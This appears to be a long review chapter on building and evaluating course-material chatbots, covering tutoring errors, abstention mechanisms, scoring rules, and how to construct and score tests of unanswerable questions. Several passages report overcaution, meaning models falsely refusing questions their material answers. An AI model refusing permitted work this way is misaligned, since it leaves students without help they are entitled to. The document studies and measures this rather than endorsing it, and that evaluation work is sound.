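The paper doesn't give the number of questions or the error rate before checking, so a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. It also doesn't report whether people marked the final questions. If the detector's own score is the measure, a low result is partly guaranteed, because the system keeps revising until the detector stops finding faults. Any error that the detector can't recognise would remain after all seven rounds and be counted as a success. "Hallucination-free" is therefore too strong a title, though the method is sensible for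 a question bank that an instructor can inspect.

### Right answers in wrong lessons

These checks are easiest to apply to a final answer, but a tutoring chatbot also has to interpret the student's work, judge each step and choose a hint. It can make a mistake at any of these points and still finish with the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models as tutors, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Three evaluators played students on 30 college algebra problems per model, asking for guidance but not the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 dialogues. The final answer was right in 88.6% of them, but on average the reviewers judged 56.6% to be correct throughout.

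GPT-4o did best, with about 75% of its dialogues fully correct. In a separate test, it solved 107 of 110 algebra problems. One reviewer accepted 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues and the other accepted 15, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the overall gap between solving problems and tutoring correctly.

Small error rates add up over a conversation. If each turn independently had a 5% chance of containing a mistake, only 57% of eleven-turn dialogues would be free of mistakes (0.95¹¹).

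The models sometimes marked a correct intermediate step as wrong or rejected a correct answer, which would be especially confusing for a student. One who doesn't trust their own algebra may then abandon a sound method. In factoring problems, some models taught general rules of multiplication instead of the particular method the problem required. Even if everything they said was true and the final answer was right, the student would not have practised what the course was teaching.

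A more recent trial in British classrooms found far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors flagged factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. In one, LearnLM asked a pupil to explain how they had got 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. At that rate, about 98% of eleven-message dialogues would contain no error. The tutors may have missed some errors, and the pupils' questions may have been easier than college algebra, but the difference is too large to ignore. Gupta's 56.6% was measured on models from 2024 and earlier, so it isn't a good estimate for a chatbot built today.

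A tutoring assistant should check the steps as well as the result. Gupta and colleagues point to a design that combines a language model with an older kind of tutoring program, in which people have written rules for solving each type of problem. The program checks whether the student's step is valid, and the language model only words the feedback. If a student working on the parallel line writes y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), the program can confirm that the step is correct before the model replies. This keeps the model from rejecting correct work, as long as it follows the program's result. But someone has to write the rules for each type of problem, so students still depend on the language model to check exercises that the rules don't cover.

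## When should the chatbot say that the course material does not answer?

If the syllabus gives no date for Assignment 2, further checking won't find one, so the chatbot should abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient. But a chatbot that abstains too readily will also decline questions that the course material does answer. The builder has to decide how sure the chatbot must be before it answers.

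### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues, who blame much of models' guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", propose a scoring rule that makes this trade-off explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence level. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

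p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's example gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks. They consider it impractical to match a benchmark's penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An instructor knows both and can set the penalty to match the harm. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is right, exceeds c/(1 + c).

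If late work loses 10% a day and the chatbot gives a deadline two days too late, a student who relies on it loses 20% of the mark. The correct date would only have saved a minute of searching. A penalty of 19 for a wrong answer, which requires 95% confidence, may still be too low. When the syllabus has no date, the exact penalty hardly matters, because even a model that guessed the right week would have only about a one in seven chance of naming the right day.

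A wrong analogy usually does less harm. If the chatbot compares a stack to a queue at a shop, the student will expect the oldest item to come out first, when a stack returns the newest. That may cause an hour of confusion, but the first exercise will probably reveal the mistake. A penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%, could be reasonable here, but not for a misconception that would last until the exam.

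Abstaining can also harm the student. If the harm is a, the chatbot should answer when p exceeds (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 3, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. These values roughly fit a student revising the night before an exam with nobody to ask.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe p directly. Builders use indirect signs of it, and each sign misses some kinds of error.

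### Telling the model to say "I don't know"

The simplest mechanism is an instruction in the prompt. *BLADE*'s prompt tells the model to use only the supplied context and to say when the sources are insufficient. The study of that assistant measured quiz scores and how students used it, but not the accuracy of its answers.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested such an instruction on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 300 questions with enough evidence to answer them and 300 without. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that lacked enough evidence, and the largest model answered 48.7%. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

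Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got a much better result when the answer was missing. Three small models, told to abstain if the context was insufficient, answered at most 1% of such questions. The results probably differ mostly because Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer, whereas many of Chen's questions came with part of the evidence or a passage on exactly the right subject. Setiawan's models also had to write "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, which may have helped by making the choice explicit.

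A course chatbot's search will sometimes find nothing useful and sometimes find only part of the answer. A question about parking permits should retrieve nothing useful, so an instruction to say that the course material does not answer will probably work. "Can I hand in Assignment 2 on Sunday?" may retrieve the late policy without the deadline, and the model could then answer from the policy alone.

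Larger models also have trouble following the instruction. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions whose passages never justified an answer, and the model abstained on only 5.1% of them. A prompt designed to encourage abstention raised this to 38.7%. On a test of checking factual claims, the same approach made GPT-5.1 abstain 84.3% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 62.6% to 40.0%. An instructor therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one kind of question will work on another.

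### When the passage itself is wrong

An instruction to abstain works even less well if a passage contains a plausible wrong answer. Setiawan created such passages by replacing the correct answer with another of the same type. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. The model received the altered passage with four others that did not contain the answer. Setiawan could do this for 532 of the study's 1,000 questions.

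The study compared three prompts and two additional checks. These figures are averages across the three models and two sets of questions.

| Prompt or check | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
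| Check passages against an answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the plain instruction to abstain, 63% of the answers based on misleading passages repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The share that repeated the error ranged from 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and the questions. When the passages were correct, the instruction eliminated 378 answers, 45.8% of which had been right.

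In a sense, the models were following the instruction, which was to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The altered passage did contain enough to answer. An outdated syllabus creates the same problem, because it gives a clear but possibly wrong date for the right assignment.

The two checks in the last rows have the model answer again from memory, without any passages. One abstains if the two answers disagree. The other uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier and abstains if any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both stop many planted errors, but they also discard a third to a half of the answers the model would otherwise get right.

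Neither check would catch an outdated deadline. The model has no memory of this term's date, and both checks accept the answer from the passages when the model has no confident answer from memory. They could also suppress the answer the instructor wants when a course departs from common usage, for example if the textbook starts the natural numbers at one and the model's answer from memory starts them at zero. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them.

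The models tested had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may resist planted errors better. But one of the models tested was Llama 3.1, which CourseChat uses.

### Relevance thresholds and topic filters

A builder can also use a relevance threshold instead of leaving the decision to the model. *Mobile-Accessible Seamless Agent (MASA)*, by Zhao, Mafaiti and colleagues, describes a course chatbot in which the teacher sets this threshold, the minimum match between question and passage. If no passage reaches it, the chatbot tells the student that it doesn't know. CourseChat has a similar threshold for each course, which students can raise but not lower.

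A relevance threshold works well for questions far from the course material, since no passage will resemble them. It fails when a passage is similar to the question but doesn't contain the answer, such as when a student asks for Assignment 2's deadline and the passage gives Assignment 3's.

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tested thresholds in searches of software code, choosing each threshold on one group of projects and applying it to others. When the test included artificial cases with no relevant file, a threshold raised the share of searches handled correctly from 46.1% to 49.6% for one method. With only naturally occurring cases, thresholds didn't improve any method. The test used code rather than course material, but the result is a reason to set the threshold separately for each course, using real questions that its material doesn't answer.

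A topic classifier examines the question instead of the passages. CourseChat sorts messages into types such as social remarks, course questions and follow-ups, using fixed rules for the obvious cases and a short call to the language model for the rest. Such a classifier can keep the chatbot from citing a textbook in reply to "thanks" and can redirect off-topic requests, such as one for football scores.

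The chatbot can't reliably recognise an unanswerable question about the course from its wording alone, because "When is Assignment 2 due?" looks the same whether or not the syllabus contains the date. Chen and colleagues tested how much the wording reveals by giving a classifier pairs of different questions, one answerable from its accompanying passages and one not, without showing it the passages. The classifier ranked the answerable question higher 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

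### Judging whether the passages suffice

A sufficiency check tests whether the retrieved passages contain everything the answer needs. *SURE-RAG* (2026) counts evidence as insufficient if a necessary fact is missing, if the passages mention the right subject but not the connection the answer requires, or if they conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. For example, a late policy that doesn't state the deadline is insufficient when the answer depends on that deadline, even though the policy is highly relevant.

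A language model can judge whether the course material answers a question if the prompt tells it to ignore its own knowledge. The prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026) instructs the model to mark the context insufficient when it lacks the answer, even if the model knows the answer from training, and to list what is missing. For the question about handing in work on Sunday, the model could report that the deadline is missing, and the chatbot could search for it before saying that the material does not answer.

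Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a check that needs less computation and runs before the model writes an answer. It adds together three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model's internal calculations resemble those it makes when the evidence is sufficient. Given one case with sufficient evidence and one without, RINSE ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so 78.4% of the time when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. RINSE typically took 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

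Although RINSE was good at ranking, it was not a very effective filter. When the researchers placed it in front of the 12 models, the share of questions without enough evidence that the models still answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of questions with enough evidence that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Suppose students ask 1,000 questions and the material answers 900 of them. At those rates, the filter would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and block about 70 supported ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about deadlines, but it would not be for explanations.

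A sufficiency check also has no defence against the outdated syllabus, which contains a complete answer.

### Confidence, and a test with invented names

The model's own confidence can be an unreliable guide to when the chatbot should give no answer. A builder can estimate that confidence by prompting the model to rate it, or by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. But a model can be consistently wrong, and confidence based on memory is of little use for facts that were never in the training data, such as course deadlines. Chen and colleagues included a test built from invented news events, which no model could have memorised. On that test, four methods that judged the evidence from a generated answer ranked the cases correctly only 50% to 52% of the time.

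Nguyen and colleagues' Twin Worlds method tests whether an answer depends on the passages or on what the model learned in training. The software replaces the names of people, places and organisations in both the question and the passages with invented ones, keeping everything else the same. The model answers the altered question, and the software then restores any original names in the answer. If the passages support the original answer, the new one should match it.

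The software does this three times with different names and calculates

score = matching answers / 3

It shows the original answer if the score is at least 0.60, which requires two matches.

In one example, the question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says that he spent much of his career as a winger but doesn't mention that season. The model answered "winger" in all five ordinary attempts. When invented names replaced Bale's, it answered "winger" once and twice said there was no information. The score was 0.33, so the system abstained.

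In the test where GPT-5.1 originally abstained on 5.1% of questions, Twin Worlds raised the abstention rate to 70.1%. A sufficiency check did about as well, at 70.7%. But on another test, where refusals were mostly mistakes, the sufficiency check refused almost half of the questions, while Twin Worlds refused 0.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 difficult unanswerable questions. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for self-consistency and 11% for the sufficiency check. The comparison is biased towards Twin Worlds because the researchers selected questions on which both other methods favoured answering. The 71% is still useful evidence that Twin Worlds catches errors the others miss.

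A course chatbot could use Twin Worlds for questions about historical figures or companies. The method is harder to apply when a student asks what a stack is, because there is no name to replace, and the researchers exclude mathematical and procedural reasoning from its current scope. It also requires three extra answers per question. An outdated deadline would probably pass the check, since the model does take the date from the passage.

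### How repeated attempts weaken abstention

Any of these mechanisms becomes less reliable if the chatbot retries until it gets an answer, as Jill Watson does with its four batches of passages. If each batch independently had a 10% chance of producing a spurious answer to an unanswerable question, the chatbot would answer 34% of such questions (1 − 0.9⁴).

To keep the overall risk at 10%, the builder would have to reduce the risk per batch to about 2.6%. Real batches aren't independent, and later ones may be less likely to trigger an answer because their passages are less relevant. The 34% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for Jill Watson.

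Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* when they gave OpenAI's o4-mini a search tool and raised the limit from no searches to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its ability to abstain on unanswerable ones kept falling.

Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct abstention fell from about 54% to 48%, but most of that drop came from one small model, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. For a capable model, a few extra searches are probably worth the risk, especially when a question needs facts from several documents. The builder can reduce that risk by having the chatbot combine the passages from all the searches and make one final decision, instead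 of stopping at the first plausible answer.

### When "no match" is a false refusal

CourseChat's tests show the opposite cost. Shapiro and Lindemann investigated why 93 of the 400 test turns ended without a match.

| Reason for no match | Turns |
|---|---|
| Intended refusal, because the question was outside a locked module | 12 |
| Quiz follow-up whose wording didn't retrieve a suitable passage | 15 |
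| Other requests, spanning 24 topics | 66 |

Only 12 of the 93 were refusals that the designers wanted. The researchers searched again with cleaner queries for the 24 topics in the last group and found evidence for 19. The other five needed further investigation, because the material might have been missing or the index faulty. Many of the 66 turns were therefore probably false refusals, in which the chatbot declined a question that the material does answer. An exact count isn't possible because the researchers don't say how many turns each topic accounted for.

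Shapiro and Lindemann expanded the search using only words from the student's question, which recovered 11 of the 24 original questions without changing the relevance threshold. Lowering the threshold would have let in more passages, including irrelevant ones.

These results also affect how a chatbot should word a refusal. After a failed search, it can accurately say "I couldn't find this in the course material," but "The course doesn't cover this" may be false, and a student who believes it could skip a topic that is on the exam.

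Some students will recover from a false refusal by rephrasing the question. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one who asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job as a community assistant. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications, so the student asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Other students didn't rephrase, and the study concludes that even a well-worded refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues count over-refusal as a failure in its own right and report it in fewer than 10% of their 900 conversations, but a judge without access to the syllabus will miss many false refusals.

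### What to do when the material is silent

Even a perfect search of the course material will sometimes find nothing, and builders have handled this in different ways. MASA refuses to answer questions that the teacher's documents don't cover, because its designers want those documents to be the only source.

CourseChat can first widen its search from one module to the rest of the course and tell the student it has done so. If it still finds nothing suitable, it reports that the course material does not answer the question. The wider search helps a student who asks about week 3's topic while working in week 5. However, an instructor may have good reason to lock a module, and the 12 intended refusals came from such locks.

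Marciniak, Kubis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI assistants embedded in short e-learning courses with limited textual content*, wanted their assistant to go beyond the course material. Their three-to-four-hour introduction to machine learning is deliberately brief, so they expected students to ask about related topics that it doesn't cover. Ten of the 94 questions they collected were about such topics, for example "What are large language models?"

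The researchers added selected Wikipedia articles to the assistant's sources without lengthening the course. Three reviewers rated 47% of answers adequate before the change and 53% after. The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The approach is still attractive because the instructor can approve the extra documents and the chatbot can cite them.

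In that study, a student asked what an edge case is, and the assistant replied that the context contained no passage it could quote. This was true, but the reviewers marked the answer inadequate. The researchers suggest saying instead that the topic is outside the scope of the course. That would be more helpful if the chatbot has a list of what the course covers and isn't inferring the scope from a failed search.

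Some questions are too ambiguous to answer without clarification. If a course has a midterm and a final, "When is the exam?" has two answers, and the chatbot should ask which exam the student means. CourseChat asks a short question when a message could refer to several things. Models often don't ask for clarification unless prompted to. In tests by Xie and colleagues, models with search responded suitably to only 22% of questions that lacked necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

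When the course material doesn't give a deadline or rule, the chatbot should refer the student to staff. Liu and colleagues recommend that educational chatbots always give learners a way to reach a person. The chatbot should tell the student whom to ask and, ideally, pass on the question so that the instructor can add the answer for everyone. If an exam date isn't settled, the instructor can write "The final exam date has not been announced" in the syllabus. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the search results stated that the answer was unknown.

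### Strict refusal or labelled general knowledge

The remaining disagreement is over whether a chatbot should ever answer from the model's general knowledge. Always refusing when the course material has no answer gives the instructor control by keeping out other textbooks' conventions and last year's rules. It also spares students from judging which parts of an answer to trust. This approach is easier to test too, because any substantive answer to a question the material does not cover counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues argue for it but have not yet tested it. They plan a trial with 60 students comparing a chatbot restricted to approved material with an unrestricted one.

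One reason to let a course chatbot answer from general knowledge is that a student it refuses can ask another chatbot. At the University of Lethbridge, where CourseChat runs, students already have Copilot and Gemini, which will answer without any information about the course. CourseChat could do better by replying, "I couldn't find a definition of an edge case in your course material. In general, it means an unusual input at the limits of what a system should handle." Current models are accurate enough on standard undergraduate topics that such an answer would usually clear even a 90% bar.

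This works only if the label is correct. A model that mixes course material and general knowledge in one paragraph may attribute to the textbook something it learned in training. CourseChat's model has already attributed an equation to an exercise that didn't contain it. A safer design would generate the general answer separately and have the software add the label.

Under the decision rule, the best policy depends on the type of question. For questions about deadlines, grading and course rules, the model's general knowledge is almost useless and a mistake can do serious harm, so the chatbot should refuse to answer and refer the student to staff. For questions about standard concepts, an answer from general knowledge, labelled as such, will usually help more than a refusal, unless the instructor has a reason to keep students to the assigned text.

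## How is a no-answer test built and scored?

A no-answer test includes unanswerable questions, meaning ones the supplied material does not answer, and scores whether the chatbot declines them. Without them, a chatbot that never abstains can get full marks. The test also needs plenty of answerable questions, or a chatbot could get full marks by refusing everything.

### Writing unanswerable questions

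Suppose a syllabus lists a deadline for each assignment and a penalty of 10% a day for late assignments. It lists no late penalty for the group project, and the course has no oral exam. An instructor could write four kinds of unanswerable question from this syllabus.

| Kind of question | Example | Why the material doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss on a covered topic | "What is the late penalty for the group project?" | The syllabus has a late penalty only for assignments. |
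| False premise | "How long is the oral exam?" | There is no oral exam. |
| Fact from another course | "When is the midterm in Statistics II?" | The chatbot has no documents from Statistics II. |
| Removed source | "When is Assignment 2 due?" | The instructor has deleted the date from the test copy. |

Removing the source takes the least writing and lets the instructor directly compare answers to the same question with and without the date. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

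It helps to start from questions the chatbot already gets right. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used only questions that leading models had answered correctly, then altered the passages or wording, so that later failures would come from the alteration. Some changes were small enough that the model should still answer. For example, an instructor might delete the submission time for Assignment 2 but leave the date. A chatbot that then refuses to say which day the assignment is due is too cautious.

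Students' emails are another good source because they can include questions an instructor might not think of. Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Marcel*, tested a chatbot for prospective students at Marburg University in Germany with 95 questions drawn from emails to university support offices. The university's web pages answered 76 of them. In one of the other 19, an applicant asked whether applying close to the deadline would hurt their chances.

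### Why near misses are harder

A near-miss question is harder to reject than an off-topic one because the search returns passages on the right topic, and these often contain something that looks like an answer. For the group project question, the search will probably return the 10% rule for assignments.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid online workers to write more than 50,000 questions for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia paragraphs, that the paragraphs did not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

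The researchers compared these near misses with two kinds of automatically generated question. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full credit.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best system's score |
|---|---|
| Software swaps names, numbers or other words | 89.6 |
| Software pairs a question with another paragraph from the same article | 83.0 |
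| People write near misses | 67.6 |

About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched the decoy exactly. Those systems are long obsolete, but related passages still mislead newer models. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using a copy of its wiki from 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions were about things the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour. Each question began with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game, which tended to retrieve familiar pages. When the researchers removed the scenarios, all ten models they retested abstained correctly more often.

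A test of mainly off-topic questions will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. A few are worth including, but the instructor should report their results separately.

### Confirming that the material is silent

Some questions meant to be unanswerable have answers, even when the writers are careful. Rajpurkar and colleagues reread 100 of the questions they had labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had answers. A chatbot that handled all 100 correctly would be marked wrong on those 7 and score only 93%.

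Thakur and colleagues had one language model write the questions and a different one check them. For each unanswerable question, the checker read the passages that a search returned for the question, then those returned for the answer. People then reviewed all the unanswerable questions and dropped 21 malformed ones.

Searching for the answer is also useful for a course. After deleting the deadline from the syllabus, the instructor should search every document for both "Assignment 2" and "16 October", because a slide may say "hand in your second problem set by 16 October". Searching only with the chatbot isn't enough, since it may miss a passage in the search and miss it again in the test.

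It is sometimes unclear whether a question counts as having no answer. For example, a student might reasonably assume that the 10% penalty for assignments also applies to the group project. Thakur and colleagues kept questions of this type because the assumption may be right, but the sources don't establish it. An instructor should decide how to classify such questions before seeing the chatbot's replies.

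The model might also have learned the answer in training. Thakur and colleagues checked for this by asking the unanswerable questions without any documents. The highest score was 19.8%, from a model whose training data predated the new pages, so they attribute its correct answers to guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* includes 18 questions with no answer in the documents and counts even a correct answer to them as a violation. That rule is right for a chatbot restricted to course material, but if the chatbot may also give clearly labeled general knowledge, the instructor needs a separate category for those replies.

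Replies that deny a question's premise also need their own scoring rule. One model, when asked how many points copper horse armour provides, replied that it was not a recognised item and so provided none. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because something missing from an old document may still exist. "The syllabus doesn't mention an oral exam" is therefore a safer reply than "There is no oral exam", which is justified if the syllabus lists every assessment and the weights add up to 100%.

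### Four measures

Four measures describe the results:

unanswerable accuracy = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

false refusal rate = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

coverage = questions answered / all questions

accuracy among answers given = right answers / questions answered

Suppose an instructor tests a lenient chatbot and a strict one on 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. Any answer to one of the other 20 counts as wrong. The last column shows a chatbot that refuses every question.

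| | Lenient | Strict | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 68 | 56 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Answerable: refused | 6 | 21 | 80 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Unanswerable accuracy** | 11/20 = 55% | 17/20 = 85% | 100% |
| **False refusal rate** | 6/80 = 7.5% | 21/80 = 26.3% | 100% |
| **Coverage** | 83/100 = 83% | 62/100 = 62% | 0% |
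| **Accuracy among answers given** | 68/83 = 81.9% | 56/62 = 90.3% | undefined |

A chatbot that refuses every question has perfect accuracy on unanswerable questions but is useless, so this accuracy should always be reported with the false refusal rate.

The choice between the other two depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the lenient chatbot scores 68 − 15c and the strict one scores 56 − 6c, so the strict one is better when c is above 4/3. At the penalty of 19 suggested earlier for deadlines, they score −217 and −58, and always refusing would beat both. If they do no better than this on questions about deadlines, neither chatbot should answer them.

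Coverage and accuracy among answers given also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If only 5% of students' real questions were unanswerable, the lenient chatbot's accuracy among answers given would rise from 81.9% to 89.6% and the strict one's from 90.3% to 93.9%, with no change to either system. Unanswerable accuracy and the false refusal rate don't depend on this mix, although they still depend on how hard the questions are.

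Twenty unanswerable questions are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74% for the lenient chatbot and from 64% to 95% for the strict one. With 100 such questions, the lenient chatbot's interval would narrow to between 45% and 64%.

### Why a single pass rate is misleading

If a pass means a right answer or a correct refusal, the lenient chatbot passes 79 of the 100 questions and the strict one passes 73. The lenient one seems better, even though it gave 15 wrong answers and the strict one gave six. The ranking also depends on the share of unanswerable questions, and the strict chatbot has the higher pass rate once that share exceeds a third.

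Jill Watson's 150-question test has this weakness, because its single pass rate doesn't separate right answers from correct refusals.

*Learning with Caution*, a study by Raj, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Computers in Education (ICCE), shows how much a combined score can hide. They tested four small open models on SQuAD 2.0, telling each to use only the passage and to return an empty answer if the passage did not contain the answer.

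| Model | Unanswerable accuracy | Word overlap with the right answer, answerable questions only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.4% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74.8% | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Mistral and Falcon3 have almost the same combined score. Mistral did well on answerable questions but usually invented an answer when there was none. Falcon3 declined far more of the unanswerable questions but did poorly on the answerable ones. It may have refused many questions that it should have answered, but the study doesn't report false refusals.

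The four models' mean accuracy on unanswerable questions was 53.5%, from which Raj and colleagues derive a "47% risk of receiving fabricated information". That risk applies only to questions the passage doesn't answer. If 5% of a class's questions were unanswerable, a chatbot with this failure rate would invent an answer to about 2.3% of all questions, not counting its wrong answers to answerable questions.

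Giving the two parts fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) weighted accuracy on answerable questions at 0.7 and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones at 0.3. They then added a cautionary hint to DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt.

| | Acceptable responses, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable | Weighted score |
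|---|---|---|---|
| First question set, no hint | 19.5% | 51.0% | 41.6 |
| First question set, with hint | 60.7% | 44.7% | 49.5 |
| Second question set, no hint | 65.3% | 64.3% | 64.6 |
| Second question set, with hint | 87.0% | 51.2% | 61.9 |

The hint made the model more cautious and less accurate in both sets, but the weighted score rose in one and fell in the other. With equal weights, the score would have risen in both.

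A single score is harder to inflate if models must succeed on matched pairs of tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each task had one version that the model should complete and a nearly identical one that it should decline, and the model got credit only for handling both correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and the best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5%. A course chatbot could be tested the same way by asking it for Assignment 2's deadline twice, once with the date in the syllabus and once without. It would pass only if it gave the date the first time and declined to give one the second time.

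### Detecting refusals automatically

To score the test, a person or a program has to decide whether each reply is a refusal. The simplest detector, which *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) uses for some models, compares the reply with a list of common refusal phrases. This takes little compute, but it can miss an unusually worded refusal or mistake an answer such as "I don't know of any exceptions, so the deadline is Friday" for a refusal.

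Trienes and colleagues used an LLM judge to test Marcel. The judge's prompt defines a non-answer as a reply that indicates a lack of information, such as "I don't know" or "It is not stated". Any reply with concrete information counts as an answer, even if it is brief. The prompt includes three worked examples, after which the judge outputs a short reason and then 1 for a non-answer or 0 for an answer.

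The researchers generated three replies to each question and calculated what they call selectivity:

selectivity = replies with the right decision to answer or decline / all replies

For unanswerable questions, selectivity equals unanswerable accuracy. For answerable questions, it is 100% minus the false refusal rate, so even a wrong answer counts as a success, because the chatbot was right to attempt one.

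| Model | Selectivity, 76 answerable questions | Selectivity, 19 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed (the deployed version) | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B with ideal retrieval | 91% | 93% |

The smallest model here refused more than half of the answerable questions, although it looks safest on the unanswerable ones. The last two rows use the same model. With ideal retrieval, it received only documents that people had marked as relevant, so presumably none for unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 93%, so related but useless documents had probably caused many of the errors. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because it is based on only 19 questions.

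### Partial answers

Many replies mix an answer with a refusal. During Marcel's two-week trial with applicants, someone asked what the module Basic Real Analysis covers. Marcel replied that the documents did not include this information, then listed topics that such a course typically includes. Under the judge's prompt, this reply counts as both a non-answer, because it reports missing information, and an answer, because it provides some.

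Researchers score borderline replies differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that answers only part of the question as an abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts both a hedged guess, such as "Most likely red", and a disclaimer followed by an answer as answers. This stricter rule suits questions about deadlines, because a student may act on "probably Friday".

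A yes-or-no label can also penalise the best reply. Suppose the instructor has removed the late policy from the course material and a student asks, "Can I hand in Assignment 2 on Sunday?" The chatbot should reply, "It's due on Friday 16 October, but I couldn't find a rule on late work." A judge that looks for concrete information would mark this as a failure to abstain because it gives the due date. The instructor should therefore note beforehand which parts of each question the material supports, and give partial answers their own label.

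### When the judge is wrong

Judges that score refusals are fairly accurate. Thakur and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 96% of a sample of replies, and most disagreements were over replies with an admission of ignorance followed by a denial of the question's premise. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge was right 88% of the time.

Even a small error rate can badly distort the count of something rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 10% of answers for refusals. The lenient chatbot's true false refusal rate is 7.5%, but the judge would report

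0.075 × 0.90 + 0.925 × 0.10 = 16%

That is more than double the true rate. With the same judge, the lenient chatbot's measured accuracy on unanswerable questions would be 54% instead of 55%, and the strict one's would be 78% instead of 85%.

If the judge's error rates are known, the instructor can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − share of answers mistaken for refusals) / (share of refusals recognised − share of answers mistaken for refusals)

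Here that gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 7.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates on replies that both people and the judge have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming the same rates for every model tested. A judge may label one chatbot's blunt refusals correctly but misread another's long, polite ones.

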